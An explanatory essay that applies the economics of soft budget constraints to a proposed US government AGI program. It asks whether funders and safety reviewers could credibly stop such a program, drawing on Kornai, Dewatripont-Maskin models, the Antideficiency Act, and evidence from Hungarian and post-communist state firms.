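# Soft budget constraints and a government AGI program: could it be told no?

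## What a soft budget constraint is, and what a government AGI program would be

An organization has a soft budget constraint when it can expect its funder to cover its deficits or overruns after the fact. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term in the 1970s, mainly to explain why socialist state firms could lose money for years and stay open. Economists now also apply it to banks, hospitals and public projects. The concept bears on an idea that has circulated in Washington since 2024, that the government should fund, and perhaps run, a program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of cognitive work. The question is whether anyone could tell such a program no if it ran late, overspent or could not show that its systems were safe.

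The answer matters most for safety. Hazardous programs commonly have safety gates, points they may not pass until someone with authority accepts that it is safe to continue. A gate can stop a program that isn't ready. It probably does more good beforehand, because engineers who think a reviewer might stop them test more and cut fewer corners. Both effects disappear if everyone expects the program to pass whatever the evidence.

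### The expectation of rescue

Kornai set out the idea in *Econometrica* in 1979, and a year later tried to define its two key words in *"Hard" and "Soft" Budget Constraint* (1980, reprinted 2008). An organization has a hard budget constraint if it must shrink or close when the money it was given and the money it earns don't cover its costs. The constraint softens when another institution, typically the state, pays the excess. In Kornai (1986), the more likely the organization thinks it is that outside help will cover its excess spending, the softer the constraint. The help can be a subsidy, a tax exemption or a loan on easy terms. Kornai thought that firms with soft budget constraints would respond less to prices and waste more, and that under some conditions they would demand more goods than the economy could supply.

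Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, clarified the concept by describing two organizations. One has a budget to keep to, such as a firm, a hospital or a research program. The other, here called the funder, is a supporting organization that can cover the first one's deficit, such as a ministry, a bank or a legislature. Whether the constraint is soft depends on the relationship between them. The same laboratory might face a hard constraint with a private investor who could invest elsewhere, and a soft one with a defense ministry that has no other laboratory.

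Expecting a rescue changes behavior, whether or not the rescue happens. Suppose a manager can spend $10 million on careful planning to remove a one-in-five chance of a $100 million overrun. If the manager's organization has to absorb any overrun, planning saves it $20 million on average, so the manager plans. Let *p* be the manager's estimate of the chance that the funder would pay instead. Planning then saves the organization only (1 − *p*) × $20 million on average, which is less than planning costs once *p* exceeds one half. At *p* = 0.6 the average saving is $8 million, so the manager skips the planning. Four times out of five no overrun follows and the funder pays nothing. An auditor would then find no bailout, even though the prospect of one had led the manager to skip planning. A rescue that nobody expected costs the funder money but cannot have influenced earlier decisions, though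 it may influence the next manager's.

Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, objected to writers who limited the concept to bailouts of loss-making socialist firms. An earlier paper, *The Place of the Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in Economic Theory* (1998), described the analysis as a theory of exit, that is, of how organizations come to an end. That description suits a research program better than the language of profit and loss does. A program to build AGI might sell nothing for years, and would then have no losses in the commercial sense. The question is what happens to it when its grant runs out before it has delivered what it promised.

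### Why funders pay

Kornai, Maskin and Roland also classified the reasons why a funder rescues an organization. One is the wish to recover past investment. A bank that has lent to a half-built factory may do best to lend the rest, since only a finished factory can repay anything. Economists have built a formal model of refinancing on this logic. Another reason is paternalism, as when a health ministry covers a hospital's deficit because it feels responsible for the patients. Kornai relied heavily on paternalism to explain the treatment of state firms, but *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* argues that soft budget constraints have stronger causes.

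Another motive is political, as when a minister keeps a shipyard open because its workers vote in a close district. Officials who face no voters may still want to protect their reputations, and giving a failing contractor more money puts off admitting that they chose badly. Governments also act to prevent spillovers to third parties, as when they rescue a large bank whose collapse would ruin depositors and other banks. Sometimes the motive is corruption, and the owner of a failing firm bribes the official who signs the subsidy.

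The remedy depends on the motive for continuing a program. Replacing the officials who launched it removes their reputational reason to continue, but does nothing about a spillover. For an AGI program, the spillover argument would probably be the hardest to resist. Supporters would say that if the program stops, a rival country will build AGI first. Nobody could check that claim in time to inform the decision.

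### How an agency overruns without breaking the law

An American government agency at first seems unlikely to have a soft budget. A firm can run up debts, but federal officials who spend more than Congress has provided break the law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains that the statutes known as the Antideficiency Act forbid officials to spend or commit money beyond an appropriation (a law that releases public money for a stated purpose) or before Congress has made one, and forbid agencies to accept unpaid services except in emergencies.

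Congress wrote the first of these provisions in 1870 to stop agencies from exploiting what Kornai would call a soft budget constraint. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies would spend a year's money partway through the year and then ask for more. Congress could either pay or let a government function stop, and it often paid. This is called a "coercive deficiency." Some agencies also got around their limits by pressing employees to work extra hours as "volunteers," who might later expect payment. In 1884, temporary staff of the Indian Office claimed wages that the office had no money to pay. Congress paid the claim and generally barred agencies from accepting such services in future.

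The Act carries penalties including up to two years in prison for willful violations, but the cases that come to light are mostly modest. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) covers nine violations, all of which the agencies reported themselves. The Army National Guard committed $102 million too much to bonuses over two years after a tracking system failed. That was less than 1 percent of the money available, and the official responsible received a verbal counseling. The largest violation, $4.884 billion at the Export-Import Bank, was a matter of timing. The bank had enough appropriated money for a loan, but its board approved the loan at the end of one fiscal year when the budget paperwork anticipated the next. These cases don't resemble a large program running out of money and leaving Congress to choose between funding it further and letting it end.

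A large program can usually get more money without breaking the law. The most direct way is a supplemental appropriation, which Congress passes after the regular one. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending money before Congress provides it, but Congress can always appropriate more. An agency can also move money between its own activities, and one of GAO's nine cases shows how light the restriction on this can be. In 2017 the Department of Labor only had to notify the appropriations committees before adding more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever was less, to an existing program in this way. It moved $498,095 into a grant program, which exceeded the 10 percent limit, and failed to notify them. In the next two years it moved money into the same program and sent the notices.

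Two other methods are raising the cost baseline and stretching the schedule. A program's cost baseline is the approved estimate that auditors use to measure overruns, not a legal limit on spending. When an agency adopts a higher baseline, the measured overrun shrinks or disappears, but the cost stays the same. Stretching the schedule lets a program exceed its total estimate without spending more in any year than the law allows. Suppose Congress gives a five-year, $10 billion program $2 billion a year, and after five years the work is half done. If Congress then provides $2 billion a year for five more years, the program takes ten years and costs $20 billion, twice its estimate.

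Congress can also loosen the constraint from the start. The Congressional Research Service notes that some appropriations never expire, and that others name no figure and provide "such sums as may be necessary." Congress may also grant contract authority, which lets an agency sign binding commitments before Congress has appropriated the money to pay for them. A later Congress is then left to pay for commitments the agency has already made. This resembles a coercive deficiency, except that Congress authorized the commitments in advance.

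The Act still has force. When appropriations lapsed on October 1, 2025, it required much of the federal government to stop work for 42 days. But such a lapse halts good and bad programs alike, so managers can't learn from it whether Congress would ever halt one program in particular.

### Money, milestones and safety gates

Refusing money is only one way to tell a program no. A reviewer can refuse to pass a milestone, which is a result the program promised by a certain date and must deliver to get further money or approval. A safety authority can refuse to let the program through a safety gate. These powers often belong to different people. The funder reads accounts and estimates, the milestone reviewer looks for a test result, and the safety authority needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

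A program can be soft on one of these and hard on another, and a hard limit on one may even soften another. If a program has a firm spending cap and a fixed deadline, its managers can still save money and time by testing less, which puts pressure on the safety gate. A program with an open-ended budget can afford to keep its staff waiting for six months while a safety team finishes its work. Whether it waits depends on who can order the delay and why the budget is open-ended. If the budget is open-ended because the country is in a hurry, the program will probably be under pressure to rush the safety gate too.

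Kornai's concept is about money, so applying it to gates is an analogy. It seems a fair one, since in both cases how carefully people work depends on how likely they think a "yes" is. But a funder that covers an overrun gives up money at once, and other claimants on the budget will complain, while a reviewer who waives a safety requirement gives up nothing that day. The harm may come years later, or fall on people outside the program, or never come. On that reasoning, gates should soften more easily than budgets do, unless the reviewer has a separate reason to hold firm.

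### Who has proposed or predicted a government AGI program

A government AGI program is a state-funded effort, run by the state or under its direction, to build AGI. The best-known forecast of one came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner predicted that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress for chips and power. The precedent he gave for money on that scale was the spring of 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks of waking up to Covid. He did not expect outright nationalization. The leading laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily, or the government might deal with them as the Pentagon deals with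 Boeing or Lockheed Martin. (A company in that position would have two possible rescuers, the state and its own investors.)

Aschenbrenner's chapter also describes a safety gate under pressure. Officials see ambiguous signs that the next system might go wrong and consider delaying a training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the American models and is racing ahead. Money is not a constraint here, and the pressure to proceed comes entirely from fear of losing. Yet Aschenbrenner counts safety as a reason for a national project, because competing companies might each rush, while a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to be cautious. He admits he isn't confident that a government would handle such choices competently. The argument also depends on the lead being real and on officials believing in it, which the officials in his example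 no longer do.

The proposal became official advice in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put it first among the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The report, which all 12 members approved, called on Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. Specifically, it asked for broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, with funding to match, and for a "DX rating" for items that AI development needs. DX is the top priority grade in the system that lets the government's defense orders go ahead of other orders at suppliers.

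The recommendation sets no cost limit, milestone or safety gate, which is unsurprising in a passage of a few sentences, and a statute could add them. But everything it does specify would help the program go faster. Multiyear contracts could also make a later refusal expensive, depending on what Congress would owe if it cancelled them. The Commission also defines AGI in two ways. It describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains," then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar. The program could use the lower bar to claim success early or the higher one to ask for more time, and a reviewer would struggle to prove it wrong either way. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper for the Commission, still cited the 2024 definition in March 2026.

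Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to be carried out through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), one attempt to fill in those details, followed a year's work on how to set up and secure a national effort, and warned that it would not be easy. It started from the judgment that Chinese espionage had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

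In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) favored a program modeled on Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Each of those projects took about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, roughly $100 billion at today's scale, but the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and spread its benefits widely. Their program would fund education, health care, energy supply and safety research as well as AGI itself. This openness should make milestones harder to misreport, because outsiders can see whether a health care system works. The broad spending might also make the program's funding harder to refuse, because a program that pays for schools, power plants and small-business support in every state gains defenders in every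 state, which strengthens the political motive to rescue it.

The choice of model was still in dispute in the fall of 2026, when Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. Partial government ownership, another kind of state involvement, had become a live topic in Washington in June, when President Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" with the AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. A company partly owned by the government would still set its own goals and dates, so a shareholding is not an AGI program. But it would give the government an investment to protect if the company later ran short of money.

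## Why a funder keeps paying for a failing project

A government with an investment to protect may keep paying for a failing project even if its officials are honest, face no election and feel no duty toward the people they fund. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, built the standard model of this behavior. They accepted that political pressures matter, but asked whether a funder who cared only about money would also rescue failing projects. They concluded that such a funder normally would, and that hard budget constraints are more difficult to explain than soft ones.

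### A project not worth starting but worth finishing

In the model, a manager with no capital asks a funder to pay for a project. Good projects take one period and poor ones take two. Each uses one unit of capital (say, $10 billion) per period and returns nothing until it is complete. The manager knows from the start which kind of project it is, but the funder finds out only after committing the first unit. After the first period, a poor project has returned nothing and needs another unit.

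The manager also gets private benefits that the funder can't claim, such as experience, reputation and perks. Dewatripont and Maskin focus on the case where the manager of a poor project gains from finishing it and loses if the funder stops it. A believable threat to stop would then keep managers with poor projects from applying.

An example, with numbers that don't come from the paper, shows why nobody believes the funder's threat to stop a poor project. A good project returns 1.5 to the funder, and a poor one returns 1.3 after supervision costs. The poor project's manager gains 0.2 if it is finished and loses 0.1 if the funder stops it. A fully informed funder would never start a poor project, because it costs 2 and returns only 1.5, even counting the manager's gain. But once the funder has spent the first unit, finishing the project costs only 1 more and returns 1.3. The funder loses 0.7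 in total if it finishes and 1 if it stops, so it finishes.

In general, let *R* be what a finished poor project returns to the funder and *E* the manager's private benefit from finishing. The budget constraint is soft, and the project wasteful, when

*R* > 1 and *R* + *E* < 2.

The left-hand condition makes the funder continue, and the right-hand one means that nobody should have started.

The funder keeps paying because it ignores the money already spent, as textbooks advise. This differs from the sunk cost fallacy, in which people keep spending because they can't bear to have wasted what they already spent. The funder has a commitment problem. It would like to announce that it never pays for a second period, but managers can do the same calculation as the funder and see that it will. Writing the rule into a contract doesn't help, since both sides will want to change the contract when the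 time comes.

Good projects can also go unfunded. Suppose 70 percent of applicants have good projects. The funder then earns 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.14 per applicant, compared with 0.35 if the managers of poor projects did not apply. If fewer than about 58 percent have good projects, the funder expects to lose money and does better to fund nobody.

Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, admitted a gap in this reasoning. A funder that deals with many managers might refuse one rescue as a warning to the rest, but the models assume that a reputation for toughness doesn't work. That is a strong assumption for a bank with hundreds of borrowers, but it seems more reasonable for a national AGI program. There would be only one, so Congress would bear the whole loss from stopping it, and the resulting reputation could deter only the managers of other kinds of projects, who might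 well regard the AGI program as a special case.

A government has political motives for rescuing a project in addition to the financial one, so it is likely to be softer than the funder in the example. If it cares about the welfare of everyone involved, it counts the manager's private benefit as a reason to finish. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that it then finishes the project if the return and the benefit together exceed 1. A project that would return only 0.9 qualifies, because the manager's 0.2 brings the total to 1.1. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, note that a government that also values the jobs a project provides has an even stronger reason to finish it.

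Refinancing also depends on who makes the decision. Maskin describes a variant by Li in which managers share the decision with the funder, and refinancing goes ahead if either side wants it. Suppose finishing a project would cost another 1 and return only 0.8. A funder deciding alone would stop and save 0.2. But the manager is better off by 0.3 if the project continues, so the funder would have to pay the manager 0.3 to agree to stop. That is more than the funder would save, so it lets the project continue. Officials who run a program and also advise on its renewal have some of the same power.

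### One funder or several

If the money is instead divided between two funders with one unit each, the original funder has nothing left for a second period, so a poor project has to find a new funder. The finished project's return depends partly on how carefully the original funder supervised it, which the new funder can't observe. The new funder demands a share of the proceeds large enough to recover its unit. Since the original funder now keeps only part of what its supervision earns, it supervises less. If the return falls from 1.3 to 0.9 as a result, it no longer covers the 1 unit still needed, so the project stops. Managers with poor projects foresee this and no longer apply.

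| Outcome | Funders' net gain | Manager's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Good project, complete after one period | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Poor project, stopped after one period | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Poor project, finished by a single funder | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Poor project, if divided funders finished it | −1.1 | 0.2 |

The 0.9 is a simplification. Under the model's exact assumptions, an original funder who expects no refinancing stops supervising altogether, and the return falls to zero. Any figure below 1 leads to the same decision.

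The discipline comes from making rescue less attractive, and it depends on the new funder not knowing what the earlier funder's inspections found. If an official tried to improve the arrangement by having the two funders share their inspection reports, the budget constraint would soften.

Several funders may also fail to agree on a rescue. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Huang and Xu in which two funders each have private information about which of two rescue plans is better, but each profits more from the plan its own information suggests is worse. Neither has a reason to share its information honestly, so they may do better to close the project.

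The American government lacks this protection, even though an appropriation normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Needing all three makes a rescue slower, but they draw on the same Treasury and none of them has to recover its own capital from a finished project, so the supervision mechanism doesn't apply. Dewatripont and Maskin attribute soft budget constraints in centralized economies to a funder that has too much ready money and can print more if it needs to.

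Even a rich funder is more likely to refuse a project when it has better uses for its money. Maskin and Xu report work by Berglöf and Roland in which a bank with enough good new projects turns away an old one, even though finishing it would be profitable. The economic historian Mark Harrison found something similar in Soviet archives on a failed prewar attempt to build an aircraft engine around a steam turbine. Budgets for individual projects softened once costs were sunk, as the model predicts, but they also hardened periodically. The Soviet authorities rationed research money across projects and over time, which probably helps explain why a single state funder could sometimes refuse. An AGI program would face less competition for money if its supporters persuaded Congress that nothing else mattered as much.

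Having a single producer also causes trouble. In a model by Segal that Maskin summarizes, a monopolist could cut its costs for free but may profit from staying inefficient, because the government will subsidize a loss-making firm whose output the public needs. This strategy fails when there are many producers, since an inefficient firm would probably lose the subsidy to another. If the leading AI laboratories merged into a national project, as Aschenbrenner thought they might, the United States would have both a single producer and a single main funder.

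But dividing the funders can also deter excellent projects that take two periods, because after one period they look exactly like poor ones. Suppose a capable manager can choose between a quick project that returns 1.5 on one unit of funding and a slow one that returns 3 on two units. The slow project earns twice as much. But if divided funders believe that nearly every unfinished project is poor, they refuse the second unit. Capable managers then choose quick projects, which leaves only poor projects unfinished and makes the funders' belief correct.

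Large funders can support a better outcome if they expect capable managers to choose slow projects. Suppose 90 percent of managers are capable and all the capable ones choose slow projects. The projects then earn at least 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 per applicant, even if the poor projects return nothing. Quick projects would earn only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 per applicant.

This result makes it difficult to recommend the hardest possible budget constraint for an AGI program. When the program misses a deadline, its supporters will say it is slow but excellent, its critics will say it is poor, and the evidence at the time may fit both views. Sometimes the supporters are right, as they were about an American fusion laboratory that succeeded after missing its deadline. A funder that never refinances late projects will lose some that would have succeeded.

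### A safety gate in the same terms

Dewatripont and Maskin wrote about credit, and their model contains no accidents, safety reviewers or rival countries. It is easy to add a safety gate to the example, but the extended example below is an illustration, not a result from the literature.

Suppose there is a single funder, the gate comes after the first unit of spending, and finishing the poor project would impose an expected harm of 0.8 on people outside it (for instance, a one-in-ten chance of damage worth 8). Finishing then costs 1.8, which is the unit still needed plus the expected harm. It brings in only 1.3, or 1.5 with the manager's benefit, so the project should stop.

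The funder, however, counts only the harm that it will have to bear itself, through compensation, lost votes or injury to its own people. If it bears a share *s* of the harm, it goes on when

1.3 − 1 > 0.8*s*, that is, when *s* < 0.375.

So a funder who bears less than 37.5 percent of the harm lets the project go ahead. A private lender's share might be close to zero. A national government's share would be larger because its voters would be among the victims, but some of the harm might fall on other countries or come after the responsible officials had left office.

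Rivalry raises the share of the harm that a funder can bear and still continue. If beating a rival adds 0.3 to the value of finishing, the funder's margin doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and it continues unless it bears at least 75 percent of the harm. Rivalry can also undo the protection that comes from dividing the funders, because the return rises from 0.9 to 1.2, which again exceeds the one unit still needed. Private investors might not count a national advantage as part of their return, but two agencies of the same government would. If the rival reasons the same way, both countries accept the harm and at most one of them gains the 0.3.

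Losing the race might not end an AGI program's case for more funding. Harrison observes that in military aviation each great power invested substantially in areas where it trailed the leader, because coming second or third was not a failure. An AGI program could likewise ask for more money to win and, if it lost, for more money to catch up.

The limit also depends on how much spending remains. If the gate comes when only half a unit is left, finishing is worth 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 before subtracting the harm, and even a funder who bears all of the harm gains nothing by stopping. If the gate comes before the first unit is spent, a funder who knows the project is poor doesn't want to start it. A gate is therefore most effective early on, when the reviewer usually knows least about the project.

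The U.S. Supreme Court split over a gate of this kind in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The Atomic Energy Commission had allowed a private company to build a breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit, but the company could not operate it until it satisfied the Commission about safety. The Court upheld the permit. The dissent objected that after millions had gone into construction, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." It attributed this momentum partly to the wish to save the investment and partly to the agency's own reasons for not wanting to end up with a useless plant.

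The illustration treats expected harm as a known number in the same units as money, but nobody could supply such a number for AGI. It also lets the funder make the final decision, whereas a reviewer with independent authority might refuse no matter how much the funder stood to gain. And it allows only finishing or stopping, when the usual response at a safety gate is to wait and fix the fault. Waiting generally costs less than stopping, so real gates may be enforced more often than these percentages suggest, except where delay would let a rival get ahead.

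### Screening early instead of stopping late

A funder that can't stop projects later can try to choose them more carefully at the start. In *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, Qian and Xu (1998) modeled this substitution and used it to explain why centralized economies did so badly in computing but not in nuclear technology or aerospace.

In the model as Maskin and Xu describe it, nobody knows at the start whether a project will be cheap or expensive. The innovator finds out during a research stage, before development spending begins, but the funder does not. Under a hard budget constraint, an innovator who learns that the project is expensive abandons it at once, knowing that no one will cover the extra cost. Under a soft constraint, the innovator continues without telling the funder.

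Suppose a project has an expected return of 1.5 (the numbers are again only illustrative). Research costs 0.2, development costs 0.8, and an expensive project needs a further 1 to reach completion. A cheap project earns 0.5. Under a hard constraint, an expensive project is stopped after research and loses only 0.2. Under a soft constraint, it is completed at a total cost of 2 and loses 0.5. If research and development each cost 0.5 instead, an expensive project would lose 0.5 under either constraint, so the hard one would have no advantage. This fits Qian and Xu's finding that softness does more damage the less the research stage costs. When early research is cheap, a funder that can say no can try many ideas and drop most of them.

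A central funder that can't stop failing projects relies on committees and expert reviews before work begins. This screening takes time and rejects some promising projects, and the funder may also run fewer projects in parallel. An earlier working paper, *Innovation and financial constraints centralised and decentralised economies* (Qian and Xu, 1992), described innovation as "too-early-to know" at the start and, under a soft constraint, "too-late-to stop" afterwards.

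The committees make better decisions when more can be known in advance. Maskin and Xu point out that engineers understood the physics of aerospace from the outset, so a panel of experts could judge a proposal reasonably well. The science behind computers was still in its infancy when the Soviet Union began to develop them. But there are other possible explanations for why the Soviet Union did better in aerospace than in computers. The state assigned its best people to missiles and bombs first, and Western export controls restricted its access to foreign computers.

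Later work extended the argument to large companies. In *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked why big drug companies that could pay for all their own research share so much of it with small independent firms. They argue that a company can't credibly threaten to end a project it owns outright, so it gives up some control in order to be able to stop. They found that companies with more research alliances invented more new types of drug, though this correlation may arise because companies with strong research attract more partners. They also cite Kornai's count of 87 revolutionary innovations during the Soviet Union's lifetime, 86 of them from capitalist economies. Those economies were also richer and had far larger consumer markets, so the count can't isolate the effect of budget constraints.

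### Whether AGI research is predictable

Parts of an AGI program would resemble aerospace. Engineers know how to build data centers and power plants, and a committee can compare the plans with past projects. Developers have improved AI models fairly regularly by adding computing power and data. If that continues to work, a national program can plan much of its spending years ahead. Janeway, in *Two Innovation Economies*, accepts that a government may do well to back a "national champion" when the path is clear. But Janeway argues that such champions have blocked progress at the frontier, where competitors need to explore, as they did in Britain, France and Germany in the early years of computing.

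Much of the research itself looks more like early computing. Nobody can say with confidence which training methods will lead to AGI, or whether today's methods will be enough. Small experiments also cost little compared with a full-scale training run. Qian and Xu found soft constraints most damaging under these two conditions, when prior knowledge is poor and early research is cheap.

Monitoring would also be difficult. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in an article for the IMF (2025), observed that Soviet planners could manage standardized operations but faltered when technology was uncertain, because they had no benchmarks for judging factories' performance. Competing AI laboratories provide such a benchmark. If one gets a result for a tenth of the usual cost, the others can't easily tell their funders that such a low cost was impossible. Merging the laboratories would leave only foreign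 ones for comparison, and some of their work would be secret.

The safety case is probably the least predictable part of the project. A committee can ask for a safety plan before funding the project, but it can't examine the behavior of a system that doesn't exist yet. If dangerous behavior appears only in the finished model, the decision to stop has to come after most of the money is spent, when a single funder has the least reason to stop.

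## State-owned enterprises in Hungary and after

Hungary in the 1970s was a good test of the prediction that a single state funder will keep rescuing failing organizations. Its government had told well over a thousand state firms to make profits, but it could rescue any of them. A 1968 reform gave markets a larger role, and workers received a "profit share" on top of their wages so that everyone at a firm would want it to earn more. Yet firms that lost money year after year stayed open. Kornai later compared the socialist state to an insurance company that covered every loss in full.

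### Profits before and after the state stepped in

Kornai and Matits (1984) expected to find that the reform had hardened budget constraints at least a little. They used the accounts of all Hungary's state-owned firms from 1975 to 1980 (1,636 firms in the last year) to calculate each firm's "original profit," which is what it would have earned without state taxes or subsidies. They then compared this with the firm's profit after all the transfers.

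In 1980 the state paid firms subsidies equal to 1.09 times their combined original profit and collected taxes equal to 1.28 times that profit. These transfers reduced the share of firms making a loss from 24 percent to 0.18 percent, or about three firms in the whole country. They also reduced the number of firms earning more than 30 percent on their assets from 168 to 8.

The correlation between firms' profitability before and after the transfers was 0.22 across the economy in 1980, and about zero in industry. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose in exact step, and 0 that they had no straight-line relationship. High taxes alone would not produce such a low figure. If the state had taken half of every profit and covered half of every loss, the correlation would still have been 1, and a manager who cut costs by a million forints would have known that the firm would keep half a million.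 With a correlation near zero, an industrial firm's profitability before the transfers was almost no guide to its profitability after them.

State farms were different, with a correlation of 0.86 in 1979 and 0.73 in 1980. Kornai and Matits suggest this was because profit-seeking cooperatives and private plots dominated Hungarian agriculture, and the authorities treated state farms somewhat like them. If this explanation is right, a state organization can face a fairly hard budget constraint when most of its sector is outside the state. That would be a reason to keep private AI laboratories in business alongside a government program.

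The Hungarian state sometimes closed firms, but mostly not the loss-makers. Over five years it liquidated or merged a number equal to 6.5 percent of the firms that operated throughout, although more than 20 percent had persistent losses before transfers. In light industry in 1978, the firms about to disappear had earned 21.5 percent on their assets before transfers, compared with 8.8 percent for the survivors. So a funder can close some organizations and still impose only a soft budget constraint, if it doesn't close them because they failed.

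Kornai and Matits stress that original profit does not measure efficiency, because the state also influenced prices. A firm might lose money only because officials had set its price too low, and covering that loss would be reasonable. This makes it hard to say how much the rescues wasted. The problem matters less for incentives, because managers could see that losses had few consequences whatever the cause. Kornai and Matits were surprised to find the constraint even softer than they had thought, and they saw no sign that it had hardened since 1968.

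### What managers did

A manager whose firm will survive anyway has little reason to turn down an investment. If the new plant succeeds, the manager runs a bigger firm, and if it fails, the state covers the loss. Demand for investment has no natural limit, so officials have to ration it. The Hungarian figures fit this account. The correlation between a firm's original profitability and its investment in later years ranged from −0.01 to −0.11. In industry, even the worst loss-makers invested almost as much as profitable firms.

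Profit after the transfers predicted investment somewhat better than profit before them, with correlations as high as 0.30. With more than a thousand firms, a correlation of 0.30 is unlikely to be due to chance, although Kornai and Matits treated these correlations as no different from zero. The result supports their case, because it suggests that a firm's growth depended more on how the state had treated it than on its own performance.

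Kornai argued that soft constraints also make firms respond less to prices. If steel becomes more expensive, a firm with a hard constraint has to use less steel or earn more. A Hungarian firm could instead ask the price authority to raise the price of its product, or ask for a larger subsidy, which made time spent with officials valuable. Kornai and Matits concluded that good connections with the authorities mattered much more than how customers received a firm's products, and that the rules kept changing partly because firms lobbied. This was more a judgment than a measurement. When they tested whether large firms, priority sectors or well-connected managers got better treatment, the results were inconclusive.

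China provides more direct evidence on managers. Djankov and Murrell (2002), in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*, describe a study by Li and Liang of 681 firms there between 1980 and 1994. Li and Liang identified three sources of losses that managers might have been able to reduce: staff who produced nothing, bonuses above the official limit, and investments with poor returns. Without the poor investments, the average firm's profit margin would have been 2.3 percent instead of −8.7 percent. Excess bonuses accounted for 39 percent of total losses. Yet firms in financial trouble did not cut back on any of the three.

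Li and Liang took this as a sign that the firms expected a bailout. Their study counts cleaners among the staff who produced nothing, which is harsh. Managers also may not have been free to dismiss people, but that can't explain why managers of failing firms kept paying bonuses above the legal limit. The data end in 1994, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese state firms behave now.

### What hardened budgets after 1989

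After the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, budget constraints hardened faster in some places than in others, which let economists compare the results. Djankov and Murrell combined more than a hundred studies of how firms adapted. They had 31 analyses of budget constraints from 11 studies, and most measured firms' growth in sales or productivity.

Firms with harder budgets generally did better. Most estimates of the productivity growth firms lost to soft budgets ranged from about 3 percent a year in Eastern Europe to about 6 percent in Russia. Abdelati and Claessens found a much larger loss in Romania, about 14 percent a year, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in financing from state banks (roughly, a typical difference between firms). Persistent loss-makers there got about 50 percent more bank credit relative to their revenue than firms that had recovered, and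 they shed fewer workers. The combined result is highly statistically significant in Eastern Europe and weaker, though still significant, in the former Soviet republics. But budget constraints were not much of a guide to which firms would succeed, because they explained well under 1 percent of the variation between firms that remained after accounting for other factors.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Governments rescue firms that perform badly, so subsidized firms would look worse even if subsidies did no harm. Djankov and Murrell gave more weight to the studies that handled this problem best and still found the effect, but they admit that no study solved the problem completely.

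Kornai defined softness by what managers expect, and a survey in Mongolia came closest to measuring that. Researchers asked the managers of 249 firms in the country's privatization program how much of a fall in revenue the government would make up if jobs were at risk. Nearly three-quarters expected no help. Among managers of firms in which the central government still held a majority, almost half expected some. The researchers estimated that privatization had reduced the share of firms with soft budgets from 78 percent to 23 percent.

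Who the new owners were made a big difference. Djankov and Murrell found that selling firms to outsiders produced about 50 percent more restructuring than selling them to their own managers and workers. Worker ownership did not help firms in Eastern Europe and harmed them in the former Soviet republics. Carlin, Fries and colleagues (2001), in *Competition and Enterprise Performance in Transition Economies*, got a less favorable result for private ownership when they surveyed 3,300 firms in 25 countries and measured growth in sales and in sales per employee over three years. Among firms that dated from before the transition, private ones did not perform significantly better than state ones, possibly because the average combined good and bad private owners. State firms did, however, develop significantly fewer new products, and soft budget constraints were broadly harmful.

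Competition mattered too. Djankov and Murrell report that a typical study found firms in highly competitive industries to be 20 to 30 percent more productive than monopolies, although competition from imports seemed to hurt firms in the former Soviet republics. Carlin and colleagues also found that competition had an important effect, but more of it was not always better. Djankov and Murrell ranked competition second to outside ownership in Eastern Europe, while hardened budgets ranked second in the former Soviet republics. Maskin and Xu doubt that competition for customers can harden budgets by itself, because a firm that loses its customers can still get a loan if the state controls finance.

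It is harder to say how much bankruptcy law contributed. A new law usually applies to every firm in a country at once, which leaves no unaffected firms for comparison. Djankov and Murrell found few studies of legal institutions for this reason. The threat of bankruptcy also depends on creditors carrying it out. Maskin and Xu note that debt disciplines a firm less if the firm can renegotiate when it cannot repay.

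Governments that stopped one kind of rescue often had others available. Romania and Bulgaria rescued firms mainly through state banks. In Poland, firms fell behind on taxes and social security payments, and in Russia, local governments granted tax exemptions. A reformer who looked only at subsidies would have missed most of this. An AGI program could likewise receive help that never appears in its budget, such as free use of another agency's computers or cheap power from a public utility.

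### A research program with no sales

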